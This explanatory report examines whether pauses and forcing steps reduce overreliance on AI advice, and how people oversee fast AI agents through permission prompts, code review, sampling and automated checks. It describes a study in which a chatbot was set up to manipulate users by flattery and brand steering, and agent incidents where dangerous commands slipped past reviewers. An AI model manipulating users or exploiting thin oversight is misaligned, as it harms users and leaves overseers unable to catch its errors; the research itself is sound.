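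Park and colleagues suggest that slower responses may be worthwhile when an algorithm advises on decisions as important as parole. But a parole decision involves far more information than a simple visual judgment, so a few extra seconds might make little difference.

### A 30-second wait, a first guess and an answer on request

Buçinca and colleagues compared several forcing steps in one experiment. They recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and analyzed results from 199 participants. For each photo of a meal, participants had to choose the ingredient with the most carbohydrate to remove and a replacement with a similar flavor but less carbohydrate, each from a list of about ten. A simulated AI made suggestions, but on a quarter of the questions it missed the main source of carbohydrate and suggested removing something else.

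Some participants had no AI. In two ordinary designs, the suggestion appeared at once with an explanation of how much carbohydrate the swap would save and how similar the flavors were. One of these also showed the AI's confidence when it was unsure. The other three designs added a forcing step:

- People had to click a button to see the suggestion.
- People answered alone, then saw the suggestion and could change their answer.
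- People saw the message "AI is processing the image" for 30 seconds before the suggestion appeared.

Each participant used two randomly chosen designs and answered 12 scored questions with each. The table shows how well people chose the ingredient to remove, with the three forcing designs combined.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the suggestion when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
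| Correct when the suggestion was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Correct on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

A forcing step reduced overreliance by 16 percentage points, but people still did much worse on the questions the AI got wrong than people with no AI. Accuracy over all questions hardly changed. Since the AI was wrong on three of every 12 questions, these averages imply that when it was right, people chose correctly about 72% of the time if its suggestion appeared at once and about 67% of the time with a forcing step. Discrimination, the gap between how often people followed right suggestions and wrong ones, therefore rose from about 8 points to about 19. But people also rejected a few more right suggestions, which were three times as common as wrong ones, and this offset most of the gain in accuracy.

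The effect was weaker for the full decision, which required choosing both the correct ingredient and the best replacement. People followed 30% of the AI's wrong suggestions when they appeared immediately and 26% with forcing, a difference that could be due to chance.

This is evidence that the forcing designs worked as a group, but it doesn't show that the 30-second wait worked on its own. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences among the three designs, but on average fewer than 50 people used each one, so the experiment could easily have missed a large difference. The wait might have reduced overreliance as much as the first guess did, or nearly all of the benefit might have come from the other two designs.

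People found the forcing designs more complex than the ordinary ones (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale). They also trusted the AI slightly less (3.72 against 3.91) and were slightly less inclined to use the system often (3.62 against 3.78), but neither difference was significant. Buçinca and colleagues also report that when the AI was wrong, people did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. This may be partly because people who trust an AI more also follow more of its mistakes.

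### Who benefits from being made to think

Buçinca and colleagues also measured need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys effortful thinking, and split participants into a higher-scoring and a lower-scoring half. Forcing reduced overreliance from 77% to 57% among the higher scorers. Among the lower scorers, it fell from 50% to 37%, which could be chance. For the full decision, accuracy when the AI's suggestion was wrong rose from 2% to 11% among the higher scorers and from 3% to 6% among the lower scorers. Only the higher scorers' increase was significant.

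Buçinca and colleagues conclude that cognitive forcing may widen the gap between people who enjoy thinking and people who don't. The evidence for this is modest, because finding a significant effect in only one group doesn't show that the effects differ between groups. When people only had to find the main source of carbohydrate, both groups improved by similar amounts (21 and 17 points) when the AI's suggestion was wrong.

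Forcing also lowered the higher scorers' trust in the AI, from 3.89 to 3.56, and made them less keen to use the system, while the lower scorers' ratings didn't change significantly. If people can switch a forcing step off, those who gain most from it may be the first to do so. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that stricter steps might suit people who don't enjoy effortful thinking, since they seem to benefit less from mild steps but also mind them less.

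### More time with the answer on screen

In *Deciding Fast and Slow*, Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) studied the effect of giving people more time after they see the AI's answer. They describe anchoring as giving that answer more weight than its accuracy deserves.

For example, suppose what you know about a student makes a pass three times as likely as a fail, and an AI that is right two-thirds of the time predicts a fail. The AI is right twice as often as it is wrong, so the odds of a pass should drop from 3:1 to 3:2, and a pass is still the better prediction. In Rastogi and colleagues' mathematical model, an anchored person raises the AI's contribution to a power greater than one. If that power is two, the AI's 2:1 odds count as 4:1, so the odds of a pass become 3:4 and the person follows the AI. Rastogi and colleagues expected more time to help people move away from the AI's answer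 when they had reason to.

In the first experiment, 47 people predicted whether students would pass a class, based on ten facts such as absences and weekly study time. They practiced on 15 students and learned that the AI was 85% accurate. They then judged 36 more students with the AI's prediction on screen. They had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds for each one and couldn't move on early.

For eight of the students, the researchers reversed the AI's correct prediction. Overreliance, the share of these planted errors that people accepted, fell from 52% when they had 10 seconds to 33% when they had 25. The average drop was about one percentage point per second (95% confidence interval 0.1 to 1.8). For the other 28 students, people disagreed with the AI about 10% of the time regardless of how long they had, so extra time didn't make them more distrustful in general.

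But judging by its overall accuracy in the test, the AI was also wrong about seven of those 28 students, and people must have accepted most of these errors. They had learned enough to notice the planted errors, which contradicted fairly clear evidence, but probably not enough to do better than the AI on the rest. More time can help people use what they know, but it seems to help little when they know no more than the AI.

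The 25 seconds were also a minimum and a maximum. People with 10 seconds had to answer within that time, so the 25 seconds may have helped by giving people longer to answer. Making people pause when they already have no time limit might do less.

### Saving time for the cases where the AI is unsure

People can't spend longer on every decision, so Rastogi and colleagues also tested giving them more time for some cases than for others. If extra thought helps when the AI is unsure, and quickly following the AI works better when it is confident, the best plan is to spend as much time as possible on cases where the AI is unsure and as little as possible on the rest.

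In a second experiment with 479 people, the AI was 60% accurate and lacked three useful facts that the participants could see. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions for each group.

| Time per student | Correct when the AI was wrong and unsure | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|
| 25 seconds, no AI | 61.8% | 61.9% |
| 17.5 seconds | 36.4% | 61.5% |
| 10 or 25 seconds, at random | 36.2% | 61.1% |
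| 25 seconds if the AI was unsure, 10 if confident | 37.5% | 61.0% |
| The same, with the AI's confidence shown | 43.8% | 61.9% |

Giving people more time on cases where the AI was unsure made almost no difference unless the screen also showed whether the AI's confidence was low or high. No group saw the confidence label without the change in timing, so the label might account for all of the improvement. Varying the time also didn't significantly improve overall accuracy compared with allowing the same time for every case.

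The first and fourth rows give an idea of how strong anchoring can be. Both groups had 25 seconds for the unsure cases, 15 more than the minimum. Even with the extra time, people who saw the AI's wrong prediction were right 37.5% of the time, compared with 61.8% for people who had no AI.

Without the label, the plan also had the side effect of lowering agreement with the AI's confident predictions to 84%, compared with about 88% in the groups with constant or random timing. Rastogi and colleagues suspect that people came to distrust the AI because they spent the most time on its weakest predictions. A designer who adds a pause only to doubtful answers should probably tell users why.

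### Pausing people when their trust is high

*Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) used the person's trust instead of the AI's confidence to decide when to slow things down. It first confirmed that trust was linked to reliance. Doctors whose diagnosis had differed from a simulated AI's switched to its wrong diagnosis 26% of the time when their trust was high and 8% otherwise. They rejected its correct diagnoses 68% of the time when their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

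In the test of pauses, laypeople with at least an undergraduate degree answered 30 science questions with two possible answers each. They got 67% of such questions right by themselves, and the simulated AI was right 71% of the time. For each question, participants chose an answer, saw the AI's answer and confidence, and made a final choice. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

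One group had to wait ten seconds after seeing the AI's answer whenever their last trust rating was above 8. Another group saw the message "The AI is thinking..." for ten seconds before the answer whenever their trust was below 5. Both rules applied to a third group, and a control group had neither. Each group had about 30 people.

The post-answer pause reduced overreliance and improved accuracy when trust was high. It also reduced the sum of overreliance and underreliance, so discrimination rose by the same number of points. The "thinking" message didn't noticeably reduce that sum or improve accuracy, even when trust was low.

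This doesn't show that a pause after the answer is generally better than a wait before it. Srinivasan and Thomason intended the message to make distrustful people take good advice more seriously, and the pause to make trusting people more critical. A wait before the answer is supposed to let people form their own view, but every participant had already spent at least ten seconds on the question and committed to an answer before the wait began.

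No group paused on every question, so the experiment can't show whether limiting the pause to moments of high trust helped. Related experiments suggest it might. Srinivasan and Thomason found that having the AI mention reasons it could be wrong worked better when it did so only at moments of high trust than when it did so on every question. They suspect people pay less attention to such reasons when they see them all the time.

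Participants also earned ten cents for each correct answer and got immediate feedback. In Shaw and Nave's study, pay and feedback made people much better at rejecting wrong answers without any added wait. The pause may therefore have worked partly because participants in the pause study had already learned that the AI made mistakes and had a reason to catch them.

Srinivasan and Thomason then tried their approach with a real language model, Llama 3.1 8B, but used explanations instead of pauses. In the control group, people with high trust switched to 56.4% of the model's wrong answers after committing to a different answer. Making a first guess gives people something to compare with the AI's answer, but they may still trust the AI's answer more.

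### Trials in which forcing steps made no clear difference

*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) reports the most discouraging result, from a psychiatry experiment in which 373 participants judged the risk of violence. Three forcing steps failed to reduce the bias caused by an AI's recommendations, particularly among people with a low need for cognition.

That sample was nearly twice as large as Buçinca and colleagues', so the failure should be taken seriously. The difficulty of the task is one possible explanation. Many people can see that the AI has overlooked the rice on a plate, but predicting violence is hard even with plenty of time. People who have little confidence in their own judgment may defer to the AI even after a forcing step has made them judge for themselves.

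Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested a forcing step with a chatbot built on GPT-4o. Their 150 participants planned a trip and researched a work presentation while the chatbot tried to steer them, for example by flattering them or favoring a brand. A separate program monitored the conversation and displayed a warning when it detected manipulation. Some participants only saw the warning, while others also had to write a response to it.

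People followed 71.7% of the manipulative recommendations without any help, 53.7% with the warning, and 63.0% when they also had to write a response. The last figure didn't differ significantly from either of the others. Each group had only 30 people, so the writing could have weakened the warning's effect, strengthened it slightly or made no difference. The experiment gives designers no reason to add the writing step.

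The warnings changed what people did but didn't make them better at identifying manipulation. In the whole experiment, 80% of participants never flagged a manipulative message. The study measured only whether people followed steered recommendations, so it can't show how the warnings affected their use of good advice.

A milder approach is to withhold part of the AI's work. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a 2025 study by de Jong and colleagues in which people relied less on wrong answers when they saw part of the AI's solution than when they saw no explanation. Showing the complete solution reduced this reliance even further, which suggests that making people do more of the work doesn't always help.

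Forcing steps might even backfire. *Who Does What?*, a review of the roles language models play in human decisions, cites research suggesting that such steps can strengthen automation bias, the tendency to accept an answer because it comes from a machine. The review also mentions "alert fatigue" among physicians, who see so many warnings that they stop paying attention.

### Before the answer or after it

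A delay before the AI's answer appears can help only if people use the time to form their own view, and asking them for a first guess makes this more likely. Buçinca and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment by Green and Chen in which people made better decisions when they decided alone before seeing an AI's recommendation. The contrast between Park's participants and Tan and colleagues' suggests that a delay without a request for a guess works best when people already have the material in front of them and know how to start.

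Some people won't wait for the advice. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of emergency medical decisions, an AI's recommendation appeared only after a period of observation. The recommendation was going to be wrong in 102 decisions, and in 31 of these, participants answered and moved on before seeing it. In 29 cases, participants had already chosen the correct answer and kept it, and in only two did they switch to a wrong answer after the recommendation appeared. The delay may have protected people from bad advice, but these counts include no comparison with instant advice. People who move on early also miss correct recommendations.

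People can check a specific claim once the answer appears, but a pause doesn't make checking easier. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. Ten seconds is long enough to reread a two-option science question but too short to check a legal citation, so someone with a citation to check would probably wait for the button to become active.

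A pause may therefore work better when it directs attention to something. Poonsiriwong and colleagues describe computer security research in which Bravo-Lillo and colleagues designed warnings that temporarily blocked a risky action. People who saw them were two to three times as likely to make an informed decision. But people get used to repeated warnings, and varying a warning's appearance only slows this down. Most experiments on pauses with AI last less than an hour, so they can't show whether people would keep thinking during pauses once they were used to them.

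People also take longer to decide, even when nothing makes them wait, if they have evidence to evaluate. In *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024), people who saw only an AI's recommendation took 41 seconds per decision on average, the same as people with no AI. Those who saw evidence, with or without a recommendation, took between 52 and 57 seconds. The extra time may have gone into reading, so it doesn't prove that they thought harder.

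That study tested a proposal from the computer scientist Tim Miller's *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023). The AI would ask people which options they were considering and give evidence for and against each, instead of recommending an answer and then trying to make people doubt it. Without a recommendation, people would have nothing to anchor on or follow blindly. Miller thinks this suits important decisions that people make rarely and have time to explore.

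Tim Miller also warns against assuming that slow thinking is better. Experts often use intuition to pick out a few plausible options, and a 2003 study of gastroenterology diagnosis found that intuition significantly outperformed a more methodical approach. A mandatory pause might help a novice more than an experienced doctor who recognizes the illness at once, though experts' quick judgments can also be wrong.

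### Better judgment or less agreement

Several of these experiments measured how people responded to both correct and incorrect advice, so they can help show whether people became more discerning or just more distrustful.

| Evidence | What slowed people down | Wrong advice | Right advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | Wait before the advice | Followed bad algorithms somewhat less | Followed good algorithms more |
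| Buçinca and colleagues | Three forcing steps, combined | Followed 48% instead of 64% | Followed about 67% instead of 72% |
| Rastogi and colleagues, first experiment | 25 seconds instead of 10 with the answer on screen | Followed 33% of planted errors instead of 52% | Little change in agreement on other cases |
| Srinivasan and Thomason | Ten-second pause when trust was high | Followed less | Any loss smaller than the gain on wrong advice |

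In all four experiments, people became better at telling right advice from wrong, which is more encouraging than if they had simply accepted less advice. But they had a good chance of judging the advice themselves, because they were looking at pictures, had just practiced the task, or were choosing between two answers to a school science question. Many chatbot users know less about what they are asking.

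Getting better at telling the AI's correct suggestions from its wrong ones also doesn't guarantee more correct decisions. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, the forcing steps made people more accurate when the AI was wrong, but less accurate by almost as much when it was right. That loss matters more with a more accurate AI, because more of its suggestions are right. If the AI had been right 95% of the time and the forcing steps had changed people's accuracy in each case by the same amounts as in the experiment, people would have gotten about four fewer answers correct per hundred questions.

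Long waits can also discourage follow-up questions, as Chen and colleagues found among visitors to the French chatbot site.

These drawbacks are a good reason to slow people down only when a mistake is likely, as Buçinca and colleagues recommend, but those moments are hard to find. Srinivasan and Thomason had to ask people after every question how much they trusted the AI. When they tried to infer moments of high or low trust from people's answers and the AI's record, none of their methods scored above 0.5 on a scale where 1 means finding every such moment with no false alarms.

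An AI's own confidence is easier to obtain, but a system that makes people wait only when the AI is unsure won't give them extra time to catch its confident errors. Extra time might not have helped people catch many of those errors in Rastogi and colleagues' second experiment. People working without the AI were right 61.8% of the time when the AI was wrong and unsure, but only 29.8% of the time when it was wrong and confident, because the facts that misled the AI tended to mislead them too. People would need new information to catch errors like these, and more time with the same facts wouldn't provide it.

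## Can people oversee AI that produces work faster than they can check it?

A ten-second pause can affect how someone judges a single answer. It matters much less when an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks by itself, works for hours, taking hundreds of actions or writing thousands of lines of code. Speed then affects scrutiny mainly by giving people more to check and less time for each item.

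### Reading speed and output speed

In *How many words do we read per minute?*, Brysbaert (2019) combined 190 studies and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at 238 words a minute, or about 4 a second. Tan and colleagues' chatbot displayed 25 tokens a second. A token is about three-quarters of an English word on average, so the chatbot produced about 19 words a second, nearly five times reading speed. Reading an hour of that output would take about 4 hours and 45 minutes. If checking it took twice as long as reading it, reading and then checking it would take more than 14 hours.

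The difference between how fast an AI writes and how fast a person can check hardly matters for a single answer, because the text stays on the screen until the user has finished. It matters when new work keeps arriving before the reviewer has checked the last batch. The reviewer must then let a backlog build up, check each item less carefully, or leave some items unchecked. Adding a delay before the response barely helps, since a ten-second wait before an hour of output lowers the average output rate by about 0.3%. The model would have to slow to about five tokens a second for a person just to read the output as it arrives.

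These ratios exaggerate the problem somewhat, because nobody needs to read everything an agent writes. An hour of an agent's work may produce a one-page result.

Still, the volume of finished work in software has grown greatly. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed in its filing to go public that Claude wrote over 90% of its code contributions in September 2026. Each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024, according to 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026). If a reviewer spent an hour on one engineer's daily code in 2024 and still spends an hour today, the amount of code that used to get an hour would now get about 80 seconds.

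The filing's figures show how much code people and Claude contributed but don't show how much of it anyone read. Some of the growth may be routine code that needs little review. But unless reviewers have also become about 45 times faster, people must be reading a much smaller share of the code closely.

### Approving an agent's actions

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask the user for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests, and the company's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%.

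If 97% of the commands are safe, a perfect reviewer would also approve 97%, so the approval rate alone can't show overreliance.

Anthropic therefore had a research vendor run an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Anthropic also ran the same commands through an automated check that can block an agent's actions. The table shows how often the testers and the automated check caught the dangerous commands. Figures that Anthropic didn't report are calculated from its totals.

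| | Automated check blocked the command | Automated check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected the command | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the automated check caught 89%. If the testers approved safe commands as often as ordinary users approve requests, they rejected dangerous commands only about 11 percentage points more often than safe ones.

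Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This drop fits approval fatigue, which resembles physicians' alert fatigue. However, the testers who got through 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Fatigue can also explain only part of the problem, since people missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even at the start.

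The testers also had little to lose, because they weren't working on their own projects. People protecting their own files would probably catch more. Anthropic published the results while making the automated check the default in its product, so it had an interest in showing that manual approval works badly. The results would be more convincing if outside researchers repeated the study with developers working on their own code.

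More time wouldn't always help, because a request for approval may not contain what people need to judge it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* describes the details of an agent's work as dense, lengthy and spread across components that can change or disappear. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without asking them first. In 31, the request showed a command but didn't make clear what it would do to the user's files. The reports cover only incidents, so they can't show how often user review prevents harm.

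### How experienced users change their habits

People give Claude Code more freedom as they get used to it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops, typically about 45 seconds.

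Anthropic suggests that experienced users stop approving each step and instead watch for problems. This could improve oversight, since people who aren't clicking through requests have more attention for the work as a whole.

But the rise in interruptions is weak evidence of careful monitoring. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. They also have more occasion to interrupt because they haven't already stopped the agent at the approval stage. Anthropic used Claude to classify the reasons for interruptions. Users interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases, and because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. Nobody measured what share of Claude's mistakes users caught.

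### Reviewing AI-written code

Programmers usually propose changes to shared code through pull requests, which let colleagues inspect the changes before merging them. AI agents now submit pull requests too, and researchers can study how people review them through public records on GitHub, a code-sharing site.

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 pull requests by AI agents and found no recorded review for 61% of them. But in projects that had both agent and human pull requests, people visibly took part in reviewing similar shares of each, 30.1% of the agents' and 30.8% of the humans'. The 61% may therefore reflect which projects use agents more than how people treat agents' code. Someone can also inspect a change without leaving a comment.

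About 26% of people's comments on the agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI agent, such as a request to fix something, compared with under 2% of their comments on pull requests written by people. Someone who tells an agent to fix an error may have read the code carefully, or may have passed on a failed test without looking at the code.

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests by agents in 2025. Their approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of their reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Their comments on specific lines fell by 22%, from 1.01 per review in the first tenth to 0.79 in the last tenth. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers hadn't simply become more lenient towards everyone.

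Yu and colleagues think the reviewers probably got used to approving agents' work and inspected it less. They argue that reviewers who had merely learned to trust good code would have kept inspecting it just as closely. But reviewers who inspect just as closely will still leave fewer comments if the code has fewer problems, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no measure of whether the agents' code improved.

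The median time from submission to review also rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5. Changes probably spent most of that time in a queue, so reviewers could still have been rushing. Time before approval is a poor measure of scrutiny because a change can wait all day and then be reviewed in a minute.

However, other evidence suggests that people do check AI-generated code. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of merged agent pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, roughly the rate for human-written code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. More rounds could mean that reviewers were more careful or that the code had more problems.

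These findings could all be true, since reviewers may look at more of the agents' changes while spending less effort on each. The comparison also depends on who counts as an independent reviewer. Agarwal and colleagues found that the developer who had started the agent was the only person to examine 40.1% of agent pull requests, while the comparable figure for human pull requests was 21.5%. Agents' code gets more independent review than human code if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less if the developer counts as the author.

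GitHub records don't show how long people spend reading code or how many errors they miss, but interviews can at least show what reviewers are trying to do. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced developers. Twelve of them worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers found agents' code hard to review and sometimes treated passing tests as a guarantee that it was correct. A count of review comments would miss the oversight they did before any code existed, when they restricted what the agent could do and worked out a plan with it.

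### 1.2 seconds per insurance claim

A case from US health insurance shows how human review can become a formality even with simple software. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected over 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. An algorithm flagged claims for tests and treatments that weren't on Cigna's list of those accepted for the patient's diagnosis, and these went to company doctors for rejection. Former employees said that the doctors signed the rejections in batches without opening the patients' files.

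At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 rejections take 100 hours. At five minutes each, they would have taken 25,000 hours, or about two months of full-time work for 70 doctors. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team created the system, said that reviewing every rejection manually would mean hiring many more doctors.

Cigna also had a financial reason to keep the reviews short. Rejecting a claim in the usual way could cost a few hundred dollars in staff time, so paying small claims was often cheaper. Signing rejections in bulk made those claims worth refusing. Cigna gave its doctors a monthly scorecard of how many cases they handled, and it expected only 5% of patients to appeal. One patient who did, Nick van Terheyden, eventually got an outside reviewer to rule that his $350 blood test had been medically necessary.

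Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said doctors could not reject claims without examining them. It said it created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that the reviews didn't deny anyone care because they took place after treatment.

The case is poor evidence about response speed. If the algorithm had taken a day to flag each claim, the doctors could still have signed 50 at once the next morning. A compulsory pause before each signature would have slowed them down, but it wouldn't have given them the patient's file or a reason to read it. The system was also a matching list that Cigna had introduced more than a decade earlier, not a language model. By ProPublica's account, the review was so thin because of the number of claims per doctor, the missing information and the money Cigna saved.

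### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring, and setting prices for health insurance. A general coding assistant usually falls outside this category.

The oversight must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. As far as appropriate, the people responsible must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, monitor it, interpret its output, ignore or override that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article names. A separate article requires organizations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

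The duty has not yet taken effect. It was due to apply from August 2, 2026, but amendments adopted that year delayed it until December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and until August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act sets no minimum time per decision and no maximum number of cases per reviewer. Its most specific rule covers systems that identify people from a distance, such as by their faces. With some exceptions, at least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, but both could still approve it after only a glance.

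The reference to automation bias may also achieve little if companies respond only with training or a warning. A reviewer who understands automation bias may still have only 80 seconds for work that needs an hour. Dhanorkar and colleagues make the related criticism that oversight rules assume oversight is feasible without specifying what it looks like in practice. A regulator could test whether oversight is feasible by asking how many cases each reviewer handles, what information they see, and how many planted errors they catch. The word "effectively" seems to allow such questions, but the article doesn't require them.

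### Checking a sample

If people can't check everything properly, they could check a random sample instead. A reviewer who examines one item in 20 can spend 20 times as long on it.

Checking a random sample can show whether a system is reliable enough to need less review. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) recommends about 3/*q* checks with no errors before skipping review for a type of task, where *q* is the error rate below which skipping is acceptable. If the true error rate were *q*, the chance of finding no errors in *n* random checks would be (1 − *q*)^*n*, which falls to about 5% when *n* is 3/*q*. A reviewer would need about 300 error-free checks to be fairly confident that errors affect fewer than 1% of items, and about 3,000 for 0.1%.

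The calculation assumes that the reviewer notices every error in the sample. A reviewer who noticed only half would need twice as many checks, and one who noticed 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did, would need about 2,200 instead of 300. The results also apply only to similar tasks and the same system, so a company that switches to a new model should start the checks again.

Checking a random sample of the work measures its overall quality but misses most individual errors. If 10 of 1,000 changes are faulty and a reviewer examines 5% at random, they will see 0.5 faulty changes on average. Missing that many errors may be fine for spelling mistakes in internal documents, but not for drug doses.

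### Automating the checks

Automated checks can keep pace with an agent and don't get tired. In Anthropic's experiment, the automated check's success rate didn't change with session length, and adding the testers' judgment would have caught only six more of the 1,053 dangerous commands.

But the check did worse in an earlier test, missing 17% of 52 dangerous actions that Claude had attempted in real use. With so few cases, the true miss rate could easily be several points higher or lower. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

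Even a good check lets more errors through as volume grows. Suppose agents attempt one dangerous action in every 1,000. An automated check that misses 11% of these would allow 110 in a million actions and 1,100 in ten million. Reviewers who performed like Anthropic's testers would allow 864 in a million, so automation would be a large improvement but would not solve the problem.

People also have to find out when the check fails. A check built on a model similar to the agent's may make the same mistakes, and code can pass its tests without doing what it should. Reviewers could look for such failures by sampling the actions the check allowed as well as the few it blocked.

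### Stopping before consequential actions

Another option is to ask for approval only when a mistake would be serious or hard to undo. Anthropic used Claude to classify nearly a million actions by agents running on its models and estimated that 0.8% were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, an agent that took 500 actions a day would need four approvals instead of 500.

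People may also give better answers to fewer, larger questions. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans it proposed, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. A plan describes what the agent intends to do, which is easier to judge than an isolated command. But people often reject a workable plan because they prefer another, so the gap doesn't show how many errors they caught. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes similar moves away from approve-or-reject requests, including letting people change a proposed action or redirect an agent partway through a task.

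This approach depends on identifying the consequential actions correctly. A classifier that sees one action at a time may not flag several harmless-looking steps that add up to a serious change. Reversible mistakes can also do lasting damage if nobody notices them in time to undo them.

Anthropic argues that laws shouldn't require people to approve every action an agent takes, because that would add friction without necessarily making agents safer. The company would benefit commercially from looser rules, but its experiment with testers supports the argument, and Article 14 doesn't require approval of every action either.

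The three approaches can work together. If ten agents each take 500 actions a day and a reviewer needs two minutes to judge each one, reviewing all 5,000 would take 167 hours. With an automated check screening everything, the reviewer could approve or reject the 40 or so irreversible actions in 80 minutes and examine a random 100 of the others in another 200. After three days with no errors in these 300 random checks, the reviewer could be fairly confident that fewer than 1% of the other actions were faulty, provided two minutes is long enough to spot a mistake.

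## Is deliberate pacing a defensible safety measure?

A designer who adds a pause to protect users has to show that it prevents more harm than it causes and that it works without misleading users. A delay on every answer probably fails the first test for most everyday questions. A pause before a high-stakes decision can pass both tests if users know what it is for.

### The case for slowing people down

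People often accept a plausible wrong answer even when they have plenty of time, and in several experiments a pause or a similar step helped them tell good advice from bad. A pause is also easy to add. It doesn't require a better model or a list of the model's mistakes, and it reaches people who would never read a guide to using AI carefully.

Users are unlikely to ask for pauses, because they notice every wait but may never learn which answers were wrong. A company that responds only to complaints will therefore make its product faster, even if some customers would be better off with a slower one.

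Better models won't necessarily solve the problem. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that as AI improves, its remaining errors become harder to detect because its answers are more convincing. They also worry that people who stop working things out will lose the skills they need to judge an answer. Calculators concern them less because they are reliable and replace one narrow skill, whereas people use language models for writing, reasoning and judgment. If pauses helped people keep these skills, hour-long experiments couldn't measure the benefit, but nobody seems to have shown that a ten-second pause does help.

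An empty wait may also achieve little, since hardly any of the people who waited for Tan and colleagues' chatbot used the time productively. Tan and colleagues suggest that educational software could fill the wait with a short question, such as what the student expects the answer to include. They also cite research on colored highlights that marked doubtful claims in a text. Readers skimmed when there was too little highlighting and found too much of it a burden.

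### When a pause pays for itself

A pause is worth adding when the errors it prevents cost more than the good answers it leads people to reject, plus the time it takes:

(share of wrong answers × extra wrong answers caught × loss from each) > (share of right answers × extra right answers rejected × loss from each) + cost of the wait

Suppose a ten-second pause leads people to catch an extra 10% of wrong answers and reject an extra 1% of right ones. Suppose also that rejecting a right answer costs $1 and ten seconds of the user's time costs $0.10 ($36 an hour). If the AI is right 95% of the time, the pause costs 0.95 × 0.01 × $1 + $0.10, or about 11 cents per answer. It stops the user from accepting a wrong answer in 0.05 × 0.10, or 0.5%, of cases, so it is worth using only if accepting a wrong answer costs more than about $22.

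| AI accuracy | Loss from an accepted error at which the pause breaks even |
|---|---|
| 80% | $5 |
| 95% | $22 |
| 99% | $110 |
| 99.9% | $1,100 |

The threshold rises about fivefold as accuracy goes from 95% to 99%, because people wait through five times as many pauses for each error they catch. A pause that made sense with a 2023 chatbot may therefore waste time with a current one. Few questions about recipes or films would pass the $22 test, but many about taxes or medicines would, and people ask the same chatbot both kinds.

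The wait accounts for 10 of the 11 cents, so the obvious improvement is to pause less often. Suppose the AI can flag the 10% of its answers that are most doubtful, and these contain half of its errors. A quarter of the flagged answers are then wrong, and pausing only on those flagged breaks even at about $4, but it does nothing about the other half of the errors.

These results assume that rejecting a right answer does little harm. If it does as much harm as accepting a wrong one, the pause does more harm than good at 95% accuracy, however high the stakes. In 1,000 answers, people would catch five more errors but reject between nine and ten more right answers. When both mistakes are equally harmful, the pause would help overall only if the AI were right less than about 91% of the time, even ignoring the time spent waiting. This could matter in medicine, where ignoring a correct diagnosis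 may be as dangerous as following a wrong one.

The assumed effects are fairly close to those in the meal-planning experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, where people given forcing steps followed wrong suggestions less often by 16 percentage points and right suggestions less often by about five. With those figures and the same cost for ten seconds, the threshold at 95% accuracy is about $18. If rejecting a right answer costs $10 instead of $1, the threshold rises to about $72.

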